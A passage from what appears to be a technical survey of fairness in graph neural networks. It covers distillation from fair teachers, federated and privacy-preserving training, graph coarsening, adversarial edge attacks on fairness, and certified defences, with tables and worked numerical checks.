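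RELIANT has a lower ΔSP than the ordinary student in all 16 settings and loses at most 0.9 points of accuracy. The largest improvement is on Credit with GraphAKD and a GraphSAGE teacher, where ΔSP falls from 14.4 to 5.0. On Recidivism with the same method and teacher, it falls by only 0.2 points. Accuracy on Credit is between 75.6% and 78.6%, around the 78% that approving everyone would give, so judging those results also requires a false positive rate.

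It isn't clear how much the proxy itself reduces the gap. In the ablation, learning the proxy alone reduced the gap only slightly, and the large reduction came after adding the term λB, which is close to an ordinary fairness penalty on the student's predictions. The ablation doesn't include a student with the penalty and no proxy, which would show whether the extra attributes are useful. A student with a simpler proxy, which marks each person's group during training and takes the average afterwards, had a lower ΔSP than the ordinary student in only 10 of the 16 settings.

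The students in these experiments still use the graph, whereas an MLP student predicts faster because it doesn't have to look up neighbours. Capetz, Sun and Subramonian, in *Fairness Implications of GNN-to-MLP Knowledge Distillation*, found that distilling GNNs into MLPs generally made predictions less fair on synthetic and real data. One possible reason is that the MLP has to use attributes to imitate what the teacher learned from edges, so it may rely on attributes that act as proxies for s. *Leap of FAITH from GNN-to-MLP* proposes a fairness-aware method for this kind of distillation.

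### Teachers trained on part of the data

Another approach builds a fairer teacher before distilling it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Data*, start from an experiment on German, Recidivism and NBA. A model trained on attributes alone, or on edges alone, had a lower ΔSP than a GCN trained on both, but also lower accuracy. Their method, FairGKD, combines the two partial models in four steps:

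1. Train an MLP on the node attributes and a GNN on the edges, with every node given identical attributes.
2. Train an ordinary GNN on the full graph.
3. Join the vectors from the two partial models and train a projector, a small network, to turn them into vectors that resemble those of the full-graph GNN. The two partial models and the projector together form the teacher.
4. Train the student on the full graph to predict the labels and to produce vectors similar to the teacher's.

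The edge-only model is fairer partly because it can learn so little. When all nodes start with identical attributes, a GNN can distinguish them only by the pattern of connection counts around them, so it can't identify a person's region unless people there have unusually many or few connections.

Steps 3 and 4 use a contrastive loss. For a node i, let h_i be the vector of the model in training, t_i the target vector, and sim a similarity score. The loss is

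$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,t_j)/\tau}+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j)/\tau}}.$$

It is small when h_i is close to its own target and far from every other vector. The student's full loss is αL_C + βL_KD, where L_KD averages this contrastive loss over the nodes. FairGKD resets the weights at every epoch t:

$$\alpha_t=\rho\,\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_C^{\gamma}}{\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_C^{\gamma}+\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{KD}^{\gamma}}+(1-\rho)\,\alpha_{t-1},\qquad \beta_t=1-\alpha_t.$$

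Each L̃ is the current loss divided by its value at the start of training, and ρ controls how fast the weights change. The rule gives more weight to whichever loss has fallen less. If the label loss is at 50% of its starting value and the distillation loss is at 90%, γ = 1 moves α towards 0.36. With γ = 10, α moves towards 0.003, and the labels have almost no effect on the student's training. This explains why fairness improved but accuracy fell quickly when Zhu and colleagues set γ to 10 or more.

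Step 3 limits how fair the teacher can be because it trains the projector to match an ordinary, biased GNN, including that GNN's group signal. The teacher is fairer than the GNN only to the extent that the partial models' vectors don't contain this signal.

The table gives accuracy and then ΔSP, with and without s among the node attributes.

| Encoder | Model | Recidivism | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
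| GCN | Untreated | 84.2 / 7.5 | 69.7 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 1.6 |
| | FairGNN | 82.9 / 6.7 | 69.0 / 8.0 | 67.5 / 2.4 |
| | FairGKD, with s | 86.1 / 7.1 | 69.2 / 4.2 | 67.9 / 0.9 |
| | FairGKD, without s | 86.1 / 6.0 | 69.4 / 7.7 | 68.0 / 2.5 |
| GIN | Untreated | 72.5 / 9.0 | 68.4 / 4.3 | 68.5 / 2.8 |
| | FairGNN | 78.3 / 8.9 | 68.5 / 4.0 | 67.5 / 2.3 |
| | FairGKD, with s | 78.1 / 8.4 | 67.6 / 1.6 | 67.9 / 1.6 |
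| | FairGKD, without s | 80.0 / 5.9 | 68.9 / 4.8 | 68.5 / 2.1 |

FairGKD's main claimed advantage is that it works when s is unavailable, which the rows without s test. In those rows, it is clearly fairer on Recidivism, but on Pokec-z its fairness gap is larger than the untreated model's with both encoders. Zhu and colleagues argue that FairGKD is still fairer than an untreated GNN that also lacks s, and suggest that attributes correlated with s leak it. With s as an input, FairGKD lowers ΔSP on all three datasets with both encoders, though by less than a point in four of the six cases.

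One FairGKD training run should also reduce bias across several sensitive attributes, since the method targets none in particular. On Pokec-z, the reductions were small. The gap between regions fell from 5.0 to 4.2 points, between genders from 3.1 to 2.6, and between people under and over 25 from 57.0 to 55.4.

*Toward Fair Graph Neural Networks Via Dual-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces FairDTD, which also trains one teacher on attributes and one on edges. The student learns from both directly, while training on the full data to recover accuracy. FairDTD adds a graph-level distillation term to supply structural information that the partial teachers miss. It also gives each node its own temperature τ, set by how confident the prediction is, because a single fixed value suits some nodes better than others. Li and colleagues report that FairDTD had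 the best fairness on several benchmark datasets while keeping accuracy high.

Neither FairGKD nor FairDTD tests whether FairGNN's fairness can pass to another model. Both use purpose-built teachers, and FairGNN appears in FairGKD's experiments only as a competing method.

### Model-to-data distillation: putting the teacher into the graph

*Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (Lina and Silva, 2026) uses FairGNN, FairVGNN and NIFTY as teachers. Its method, M2D, changes the graph so that an ordinary model trained on it behaves like the fair teacher. Others could then use the altered graph without access to the teacher or its training procedure.

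M2D has two nested optimisation problems. Let G be the original graph and G̃ the altered one, which a network with parameters θ_g produces. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta_g}\ \mathcal{L}_{dis}\big(f_T(G),\,f_S(\tilde G;\theta_S^*)\big)-\mathrm{Sim}(G,\tilde G)\quad\text{with}\quad \theta_S^*=\arg\min_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}_C\big(f_S(\tilde G;\theta_S),y\big).$$

The inner problem, on the right, trains a student f_S on the altered graph with the ordinary classification loss. The outer problem adjusts the graph until a student trained that way agrees with the teacher f_T, while keeping the graph similar to the original. The student's loss never includes the teacher's scores, so any fairness it gains has to come through the altered graph.

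M2D changes the attributes with a mask. A small network reads the student's vector h_v for each node and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each attribute:

$$\tilde x_v=x_v\odot m_v,\qquad m_v=\sigma\big(f_\phi(h_v)\big).$$

FairVGNN learns one mask for everyone, but here each person has their own. A second network scores every pair of nodes, and the new edge weight mixes the original edge A_uv, the learned score W_uv and the cosine similarity c_uv of the two nodes' original attributes:

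$$\tilde A_{uv}=(1-\gamma)A_{uv}+\gamma\big[(1-\beta)W_{uv}+\beta c_{uv}\big],\qquad W_{uv}=\sigma\big(f_a(h_u+h_v,\ |h_u-h_v|)\big).$$

The sum and the absolute difference make W_uv the same in both directions. Solving the inner problem completely after every change to the graph would be slow, so training alternates:

1. Compute the masks and edge weights from the student's current vectors, which gives an altered graph.
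2. Update the student and its classifier to lower L_C on that graph.
3. Update the mask and edge networks to lower L_dis + αL_feat + L_graph, and return to step 1.
4. When L_C settles or the iterations run out, keep the altered graph and train new models on it.

L_dis is the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's softened predictions. L_feat is the squared difference between the original and masked attributes, and L_graph penalizes isolated nodes and large edge weights. The mask and edge networks never train on the classification loss.

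No term uses the sensitive attribute s, so the only information about fairness comes from the teacher's scores on the training nodes. An organisation that has those scores could apply M2D without holding any sensitive attributes, but it would still need those attributes to check whether the result is fair.

### How closely the students follow fair teachers

Lina and Silva test the three teachers on German, NBA and a synthetic graph of 1,000 nodes, with a GCN as the student. The table gives the percentage of predictions on which student and teacher agree.

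| Dataset | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | M2D, attributes | M2D, edges | M2D, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | FairGNN | 89.1 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 93.3 |
| | FairVGNN | 92.1 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 96.9 |
| | NIFTY | 92.2 | 94.3 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| NBA | FairGNN | 93.6 | 95.1 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
| | FairVGNN | 92.2 | 94.2 | 90.6 | 93.0 |
| | NIFTY | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.8 | 94.6 |
| German | FairGNN | 92.1 | 96.3 | 96.0 | 96.3 |
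| | FairVGNN | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| | NIFTY | 91.9 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.8 |

Changing the attributes beats ordinary distillation in every row. Changing only the edges is worse than ordinary distillation for all three teachers on NBA. However, the NBA test set has about 200 players, so the 1.5-point advantage of the attribute version with a FairGNN teacher amounts to about three players.

Lina and Silva conclude that bias in NBA comes mainly from the attributes, and that German and the synthetic graph are biased in both attributes and edges. The NBA conclusion fits Dai and Wang's experiment, in which an MLP's ΔSP on NBA was within 2 points of a GCN's.

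### How much fairness reaches a new model

A stricter test is to train new models from scratch on the altered graph. Lina and Silva do this with a FairGNN teacher. They use a GCN, an MLP, and SGC, a simplified GCN with no nonlinear steps between rounds of averaging.

| Dataset | New model | Training graph | Accuracy | Agreement with teacher | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | Original | 74.1 | 93.2 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
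| | GCN | Attributes altered | 72.3 | 94.6 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| | GCN | Edges altered | 72.5 | 95.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| | GCN | Both altered | 72.4 | 95.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| | SGC | Original | 74.0 | 92.8 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| | SGC | Both altered | 74.1 | 94.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| | MLP | Original | 76.6 | 91.0 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| | MLP | Attributes altered | 74.6 | 93.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| NBA | GCN | Attributes altered | 71.2 | 94.1 | 6.1 | 16.3 |
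| | MLP | Original | 62.5 | 75.2 | 6.8 | 14.1 |
| | MLP | Attributes altered | 64.3 | 77.0 | 4.5 | 12.1 |

On the German dataset, the altered graph roughly halves ΔSP for new GCNs and SGCs, which is good evidence that the altered data carries part of the teacher's behaviour. The GCN loses 1.7 points of accuracy, nearly half of the untreated GCN's lead over a classifier that calls every client a good risk (70%). Whether the attributes, the edges or both were altered made little difference to the GCN's fairness gaps.

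The improvement also depends on few people, since the test half of German has about 500 clients, of whom roughly 155 are women. Changing the decision for about eight of these women is enough to cut ΔSP from 9.9 to 4.6. The untreated GCN already agreed with the fair teacher on 93.2% of clients, so agreement with the teacher hardly distinguishes an unfair model from a fair one.

Most of the unfairness on the NBA dataset remains. The new GCN's ΔSP of 6.1 and ΔEO of 16.3 are close to those of Dai and Wang's untreated GCN (7.9 and 17.8) and far from those of their FairGCN (1.0 and 1.2). SGC did slightly worse than the new GCN, with a ΔSP of 7.0. The two studies' data splits and tuning differ, and Lina and Silva plot their teachers' gaps but don't tabulate them. But if their FairGNN was even roughly as fair as the original, most of its fairness didn't carry over to the new models.

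That result is compatible with 94.1% agreement, up from 87.2% for an untreated model. The remaining 5.9% is about 12 players. If all 12 were overseas players and all the disagreements went in the same direction, the overseas group's positive rate would change by 23 points. The MLP trained on the altered attributes agrees with the teacher on only 77.0% of players, yet its ΔSP is lower than the GCN's. An evaluation of a distilled model should therefore report the gaps of the teacher, the untreated student and the distilled student on the same test nodes, and count the disagreements separately for each group.

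On NBA, the reported standard deviations of both MLPs' gaps are below 1 point. They describe variation between training runs. A different set of test players could change the gaps by much more, since one overseas player changes ΔSP by nearly 2 points.

The synthetic graph has a different limit because each node's group depends on its label. Group 1 contains 70% of positive nodes and 30% of negative ones, so even a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of about 40. Training new GCNs on the altered graphs lowered ΔSP from 42.4 to between 30.3 and 32.1, and reduced accuracy by up to 1.5 points. ΔEO, which the label difference between groups doesn't increase, fell from 4.2 to about 2.5.

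A teacher can also lower a student's accuracy. On Cornell and Texas, two graphs of 183 nodes each, an MLP outperformed an attention-based GNN teacher, and M2D then lowered the MLP's accuracy from 66.3% to 63.0% on Cornell and from 75.3% to 71.1% on Texas. FairGNN could have the same effect on Bail, where it was 3.6 points less accurate than Qian and colleagues' MLP.

M2D is hard to use on large graphs because its edge network scores every pair of nodes, which comes to 4.6 billion pairs for Pokec-z. The largest graph with a fair teacher here has 1,000 nodes. The computation for the attribute mask grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, so that version is the practical one for large graphs. The masks can also help with auditing. On German, several attributes shrink almost to zero, which indicates what the student had to ignore to follow the fair teacher. An altered graph still needs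 a probe for s before it is shared, since the graphs that MAPPING cleaned still leaked s.

### Testing the fairness bound with numbers

Lina and Silva prove a limit on how far a new model's gap can be from the teacher's. Let S be the student that M2D trains along with the graph, and S′ a new model trained on the finished graph. For each group g, κ_g is the KL divergence between the teacher and S. The excess loss ξ_g is how much higher a model's log-loss is than that of the best possible predictor on the altered graph. The theorem states that

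$$\big|\Delta_{SP}(S')-\Delta_{SP}(T)\big|\le b_0+b_1,\qquad b_g=\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_g}+\sqrt{\xi_g(S)}+\sqrt{\xi_g(S')}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, by which two probabilities with a KL divergence of κ differ by at most √(κ/2). The three terms come from applying it between the teacher and S, between S and the best predictor, and between the best predictor and S′.

Suppose the divergence is 0.02 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) in each group, and both models have zero excess loss. Each group contributes √0.01 = 0.1, so under the theorem the two gaps could differ by up to 20 points. The untreated GCN's gap on German was only 9.9 points. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 1 point would require a divergence of 0.00005 nats, which is 400 times smaller. If the excess losses were also 0.02 for both models, the limit would rise to 60 points. Nobody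 can measure the excess losses exactly, because the best possible predictor is unknown.

A proof that uses only κ could hardly improve on the 20-point bound. If a teacher gives everyone a probability of 50%, and a student gives group 1 60% and group 0 40%, the divergence is 0.0204 in each group, but the gap in average probability rises from 0 to 20 points. A small average divergence therefore does little to limit the gap between groups.

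The theorem also defines ΔSP with predicted probabilities, whereas the experiments compute it from decisions. Suppose the teacher gives everyone 51% and so approves everyone, while the new model gives group 0 51% and group 1 49%. The new model's ΔSP is only 2 points on probabilities but 100 points on decisions, because it approves all of group 0 and none of group 1. The new model's gaps therefore still need to be measured, even when the bound holds and the distillation loss is low.

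### Condensed graphs

Graph condensation replaces a large graph with a much smaller synthetic one, on which a GNN can train quickly and reach similar accuracy. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Fair Graph Distillation* that GNNs trained on such graphs can be less fair than GNNs trained on the originals. This is hard to correct mainly because synthetic nodes have no sensitive attributes, so a penalty such as FairGNN's covariance constraint has no groups to compare. Feng and colleagues' method, FGD, and a related one, GCARe, build fairness into the condensation itself, GCARe with an adversarial penalty. Both methods start from the original graph, so they offer another way to produce fair training data but no evidence about whether a student model keeps a fair teacher's behaviour.

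## Combining fair models with federated learning, privacy and robustness methods

A GNN that is fair when trained once on a fixed graph may not stay fair under other conditions. For example, several banks may want to train one model without sharing their records, customers may want to keep their group membership private, and the graph keeps changing after training.

### How locally fair models average into an unfair one

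Federated learning lets several organisations, called clients, train one model while each keeps its own data. A server sends out the current weights, each client trains them further on its own records, and the server averages the results into a new shared model. The standard averaging rule, FedAvg, counts each client in proportion to its number of records.

Even if each client debiases its own model, the averaged model can still be unfair. For example, two banks of equal size might each have applicants from groups A and B. Both record two attributes, x and z, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Each bank approves anyone who scores above zero.

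| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of x in A and B | 0 and 0 | +1 and −1 |
| Average of z in A and B | +1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| Score in the bank's own fair model | x | z |
| ΔSP of the bank's own model | 0 | 0 |
| ΔSP of the averaged model, (x + z)/2 | 52 points | 52 points |

Bank 1 reaches parity by ignoring z, and bank 2 by ignoring x. Averaging their models brings back the attribute each bank had dropped, at half weight, so the shared model approves 76% of group A and 24% of group B at each bank.

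A second problem is that the shared model can have no gap at any client and still have one overall. Suppose it approves 60% of each group at a client with 90 members of A and 10 of B, and 30% of each group at a client with 10 members of A and 90 of B. Overall it approves 57% of A and 33% of B, a gap of 24 points. Opposite gaps at two clients can also cancel, so a model with overall parity may be unfair at both.

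The survey *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the global fairness gap is not a weighted sum of the local gaps. *Equipping Federated Graph Neural Networks with Structure-aware Group Fairness* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a result that the local gaps set an upper limit on the global gap when all clients draw their people from the same distribution.

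### FairFed: any local method, adjusted weights

Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, leave the debiasing to the clients, who may each use a different method, and change only how the server averages. Let F_k be the true positive rate of one group minus that of the other at client k, and F the same difference over everyone. After each round, client k's weight changes by

$$\omega_k \leftarrow \omega_k-\beta\Big(\Delta_k-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i\Big),\qquad \Delta_k=|F-F_k|,$$

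where K is the number of clients and β sets the strength of the correction. The server then rescales the weights to sum to 1. To compute F, it uses secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals the sum of the clients' numbers but none of the individual ones.

This rule gives more weight to clients whose fairness gap is close to the overall gap F, even when other clients are fairer. Suppose F is 10 points, client 1 also has a gap of 10 points, and client 2 has none. With β = 1 and equal starting weights, client 1's weight rises to 0.55 and client 2's falls to 0.45. Ezzeldin and colleagues reason that debiasing at a representative client makes the shared model fairer across all clients.

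The FairFed experiments used logistic regression on tabular data, not graphs. On the Adult dataset, with the two genders split very unevenly between clients, the equal opportunity gap was 17.4 points under FedAvg and 5.2 under the best purely local debiasing method. FairFed with local reweighting reduced the gap to 1.7 points and lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 83.0%.

The local method still matters. When all clients had similar data, FairFed left a gap of 0.4 points if they used FairBatch, which rebalances the training batches, and 18.7 points if they used FairRep, which transforms the attributes. FedAvg without debiasing left a gap of 18.0 points.

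A more realistic test used US census records, with each state and Puerto Rico as a client. The white share of the population ranged from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont. The gap was 6.2 points with no debiasing. Local reweighting alone did not reduce it (6.6 points), and FairFed reduced it slightly, to 5.0.

### F2GNN: a fairness penalty at the client and weights at the server

Cui and colleagues designed F2GNN for clients that each hold part of a graph. One round has four steps:

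1. The client mixes the shared model with its own model from the previous round. The more the two models' predicted labels differ, the more weight the shared model gets.
2. The client trains on its own graph with the loss L_C + α(ΔSP + ΔEO).
3. It sends the server its weights, its fairness gaps and a balance score B.
4. The server averages the models with weights based on the gaps and on B.

The balance score measures how evenly the client's edges divide between same-group and cross-group links:

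$$B=1-|H_{same}-H_{cross}|,$$

where H_same and H_cross are the shares of the two kinds of edge. A graph with 95% same-group edges has a score of 0.1, and an even mix has a score of 1. The score ignores group sizes, however. If edges in Credit ignored age completely, 84% of them would still join people in the same age group, and B would be only 0.32.

With g as the list of the clients' values of ΔSP + ΔEO, and B now as the list of their balance scores, the weights for averaging are

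$$\gamma=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(B)+\exp(\mathrm{softmax}(g))}{\tau}\Big).$$

As printed, this formula gives more weight to clients with larger gaps. If two clients have equal balance scores but combined gaps of 5 and 30 points, the less fair client gets 55% of the weight when τ is 1 and 89% when τ is 0.1. Cui and colleagues don't explain why a less fair model should count for more, so anyone reimplementing F2GNN should test the formula with the sign of g reversed.

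The experiments divide each Pokec graph among 30 clients and NBA among 10. Each client holds the nodes within three steps of a randomly chosen person. There are two comparison methods. The first is a GNN trained with FairFed, and the second uses FairAug, an earlier data-augmentation method by Kose and Shen, as the clients' local model. The local gap in the table is the median over clients.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Global ΔSP | Local ΔSP |
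|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | FairAug, averaged | 64.6 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| | FairFed | 65.5 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| | F2GNN | 68.2 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| Pokec-n | FairAug, averaged | 64.4 | 4.3 | 21.1 |
| | FairFed | 61.2 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| | F2GNN | 67.0 | 0.9 | 8.4 |

F2GNN has the highest accuracy and the smallest global gap on both graphs. The tables don't include an ordinary GCN trained with FedAvg, so they don't show how much unfairness there was to remove.

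With F2GNN, the local gaps are four to ten times as large as the global ones, but much of the difference may be noise. This version of Pokec-z has 7,659 users. If each client had about the same number of users, it would have roughly 64 test users, and even a classifier that ignored region would show a median local gap of around 9 points.

Some work on fair federated GNNs does not concern sensitive attributes. In *Towards Unbiased Federated Graph Learning* (2025), for example, fairness means accuracy on rare classes and poorly connected nodes.

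### FairGNN as the local model

No published experiment seems to train FairGNN across federated clients. Cui and colleagues ran it only without federation, on the complete graph, where its ΔSP was 4.8 points on Pokec-z and 3.1 on Pokec-n. F2GNN had smaller gaps even though each of its clients had only part of the graph. On NBA, FairGNN's ΔSP was 18.5 points (standard deviation 16.0), whereas Dai and Wang reported 1.0.

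Three difficulties would probably arise if clients did train FairGNN:

- **Too few known attributes:** Dai and Wang's 200 known regions, spread over 30 clients, would leave about seven per client to train the estimator.
- **A weaker constraint:** The covariance penalty shrinks when one group dominates. For a client with 95% of its users in one region, the same weight would have about a fifth of the effect it has on Pokec-z as a whole.
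- **A second network to share:** The server would have to decide whether to average the adversaries too. An adversary that stays with one client learns only how that client's groups differ, which was the cause of the failure in the two-bank example.

### Debiasing needs s, and privacy withholds it

Federated learning is meant to hide each person's group from the server, but the server needs that information to compute a fairness loss. *No prejudice! Fair Federated Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Recommendation* (2023) addresses the most acute case of this conflict, in which each client is a single user. Its method slows the model's learning from users in the better-served group and speeds up its learning from the others.

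F2GNN's clients send the server their balance scores unencrypted, and even these summary statistics can reveal the sensitive attribute s. A score of zero from a connected network of friends almost certainly means that everyone in it belongs to the same group. Cui and colleagues suggest encrypting the scores in future work.

People can also add noise before they report their sensitive attribute s. In randomised response, each person gives the true answer with a known probability and the opposite answer otherwise. At a privacy level of ε = 1, a common setting in differential privacy, that probability is e/(1 + e), or 73%. About 54 of FairGNN's 200 known region labels would then be wrong.

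This kind of error is easier to handle than an estimator's mistakes because the noise doesn't depend on a person's attributes or friends. The independence condition in Dai and Wang's theorem therefore holds, as long as the GNN doesn't memorise individual answers. For two equal groups, the gap measured on the noisy answers is 0.46 times the true gap, so a measured gap of 3 points means a true gap of about 6.5.

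However, correcting for the noise makes the estimate less precise. On the 1,700 validation users of Pokec-z, it would widen the 95% interval for ΔSP from about ±5 points to about ±11. Dai and Wang's journal version of FairGNN handles sensitive attributes that people release with this kind of noise.

### What fairness methods do to privacy leaks

In *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, Surma, Backes and Zhang test whether making a GNN fairer changes how much private information it leaks. None of their experiments adds a privacy protection such as noise, which they leave to future work.

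They chose one attribute for fairness and one for privacy in each graph. These are nationality and age group on NBA, and region and gender on the two Pokec graphs. They applied FairGNN's adversarial debiasing and four other fairness methods to several GNN architectures, then attacked each trained model with attribute inference and membership inference, an attempt to determine whether a person was in the training data.

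As an earlier section reported, adversarial debiasing left the leakage of private attributes about the same overall. The other results, which the paper presents mostly as charts, were:

- Filtering and embedding projection, which remove information about s from the representations, reduced privacy leakage but cost a lot of accuracy. They were also the only methods that did not reach small fairness gaps.
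- Adversarial debiasing, an adversary on the output, and edge weighting gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. Edge weighting makes messages from under-represented groups count for more.
- Membership inference worked about equally well with every method.
- More accurate models leaked more.

The researchers also combined fairness methods with each other. On the Pokec graphs, every combination brought both gaps close to zero. On NBA with a GCN, adversarial debiasing alone left a relatively large ΔSP, and adding edge weighting gave the best fairness and the least privacy leakage. With GraphSAGE, edge weighting plus an adversary on the output did best. The NBA rankings come from a test set of about 78 players, so they are weak evidence for choosing between combinations.

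### FairMILE: shrinking the graph first

Several fair GNNs run out of memory or time on large graphs. *FairMILE* shrinks the graph, runs an existing embedding method on the smaller version, and then expands the result to the full graph. It includes a fairness term in the shrinking and expanding steps.

The first stage merges connected nodes in pairs. Each node u chooses the neighbour v with the highest value of

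$$(1-\lambda_c)\,\frac{A_{uv}}{\sqrt{\delta_u\delta_v}}+\lambda_c\,\phi(u,v),$$

where A_uv is the weight of the edge, δ is a node's number of connections, and φ runs from 0 when u and v have the same mix of sensitive attributes to 1 when they have nothing in common. Raising λ_c therefore produces more merged nodes that contain both groups. Each round removes up to half the nodes, so four rounds could shrink the 30,000 people in Credit to about 1,900 merged nodes.

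The second stage runs any unsupervised embedding method, such as DeepWalk, on the small graph. In the third stage, each person in a merged node starts with that node's embedding, and a small GCN refines the embeddings one level at a time. The GCN's loss keeps the embeddings close to their starting values and pulls together those of connected people from different groups. A simple classifier then learns the task from the finished embeddings.

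FairMILE's GCN takes the sensitive attribute s as an input, so the method needs s for every node. FairGNN can't serve as the embedding method in the second stage without changes, because it trains on task labels. The FairMILE paper therefore uses it only for comparison.

The table gives results on Credit, with all methods run on ordinary processors. The paper defines its gaps as half the usual difference between two groups, so the figures here are doubled.

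| Model | AUROC | F1 | ΔSP | ΔEO | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetMF | 74.9 | 88.4 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 240 |
| FairMILE with NetMF | 74.7 | 88.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 90 |
| DeepWalk | 75.1 | 88.4 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 570 |
| FairMILE with DeepWalk | 74.6 | 88.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 112 |
| GCN | 72.8 | 82.8 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 2,266 |
| FairGNN | 71.1 | 83.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3,202 |

FairMILE with NetMF is about 35 times as fast as FairGNN here and has a smaller ΔSP. But plain NetMF, which uses only the edges, already had a ΔSP less than half the GCN's. All the F1 scores above 88 are also within a point of what approving everyone would score.

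The results on two other graphs are less convincing. On German, both FairGNN and FairMILE with NetMF had gaps of zero and an F1 of 82.35% in every run, which is what a classifier gets by labelling every client a good risk. On Pokec-n, FairMILE with DeepWalk cut the gap between regions from 0.8 points to 0.3, but F1 fell from 61.4% to 55.0%, a large loss for such a small reduction in the gap.

The FairMILE paper also proves that the average embeddings of two groups differ by at most 2(1 − β), where β is the lower of the two groups' shares of people with at least one neighbour in the other group. The limit is 0.08 on German and 0.65 on Credit, and the largest possible difference is 2. Like FairProp's projection, this limits only the difference between averages, so it doesn't guarantee a small ΔSP.

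Graph condensation, covered in the previous section, appears to do worse. Luo and colleagues compare several models on an original graph and a condensed version of it, without naming the dataset. On the condensed graph, FairGNN's ΔSP rose from 6.2 to 12.3 points and its ΔEO from 3.7 to 9.1, while a plain GCN's ΔSP rose from 5.4 to 12.0. FairGNN was no fairer than the plain GCN on either graph, so the comparison shows that condensation increases bias but not that it makes an effective debiasing method fail.

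### Prompts and adapters for pretrained graph models

A pretrained graph model is an encoder already trained on a large graph. Users can adapt it to a new task without changing its weights, either by adding a learned vector to the input attributes (a prompt) or by training a small network on the encoder's output (an adapter). FairMILE's refinement stage resembles an adapter because it trains a small network on finished embeddings, but the FairMILE paper does not test it on a pretrained GNN.

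FairGNN's penalties don't depend on the encoder's internals, so they could be used to train an adapter directly. The frozen encoder's vectors would still contain the sensitive attribute s, so sharing them would be as risky as without the adapter.

Adding the same prompt vector to every node is a weaker way to improve fairness than giving different nodes different prompts. In an encoder that averages over neighbours, a shared prompt shifts both groups equally, so it can affect fairness only through the network's nonlinear steps.

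### What happens when someone alters the graph

Changes to the edges can increase the bias of a trained fair model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured how much ΔSP rises when an attacker alters a small share of the edges to make predictions less fair. The attacker could alter up to 5% of the edges on Facebook and Pokec and 1% on Credit. The Facebook graph is a small friendship network with gender as the sensitive attribute. The models in the table were trained on the original graph and then made predictions on the altered one.

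| Model | Facebook ΔSP | Pokec ΔSP | Credit ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 5.3 → 8.1 | 7.1 → 5.1 | 13.3 → 13.6 |
| GCN with a parity penalty | 3.1 → 6.8 | 2.4 → 6.0 | 0.6 → 3.0 |
| FairGNN | 2.0 → 3.2 | 1.4 → 2.6 | 2.7 → 2.8 |
| EDITS | 0.3 → 5.6 | 1.9 → 4.3 | 7.5 → 7.6 |

FairGNN's gap nearly doubled on Pokec, but on all three graphs it stayed well below the plain GCN's gap on the unaltered graph. On Facebook and Pokec, it also rose less than those of the other two fair methods. FairGNN's increase on Facebook could be noise, since each figure comes from only three runs and its standard deviation there was about 2 points.

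Random changes to the edges did not noticeably raise FairGNN's fairness gap on any of the graphs, so ordinary data errors are probably less of a concern than deliberate changes.

Training on a graph that someone had already altered raised FairGNN's ΔSP on the Credit dataset from 6.7 to 8.1 points, which is within the variation between runs. EDITS's ΔSP rose from 6.4 to 11.3 points.

Monitoring accuracy would not reveal these changes, because FairGNN's accuracy moved by at most half a point in the first experiment. An operator therefore needs to measure the fairness gaps again whenever the graph changes, which requires current values of the sensitive attribute s.

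### ELEGANT: a certificate for an existing model

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, offer a guarantee against such changes. Their method, ELEGANT, wraps a trained GNN without retraining it. The user sets a threshold η for the fairness gap and names the vulnerable nodes, whose attributes and edges someone might alter. ELEGANT then works as follows:

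1. Add random noise to the vulnerable nodes' attributes and randomly flip some of their edges.
2. Run the GNN on the noisy graph and check whether the gap among the test nodes is below η.
3. Repeat many times and estimate how often the gap stays below η.
4. Calculate how much someone could alter the graph without changing the majority result.
5. Among the noisy runs that qualify, output the predictions with the smallest gap.

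The certificate relies on a property of random noise. If the result holds in a large majority of noisy versions of the graph, a small change can't shift enough of them to overturn it. For attributes, if a share p of the runs stays below η, the largest safe change is

$$\epsilon_X=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, ε_X is 1.16. This limits the combined size of all the changes to the vulnerable nodes' attributes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. A separate calculation gives the number of edges that someone can change.

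More noise allows larger changes but worsens the predictions. Because ELEGANT estimates p from a sample, its guarantee has a small probability of failing.

The certificate has a narrow scope:

- It covers changes made after training, and only to the vulnerable nodes.
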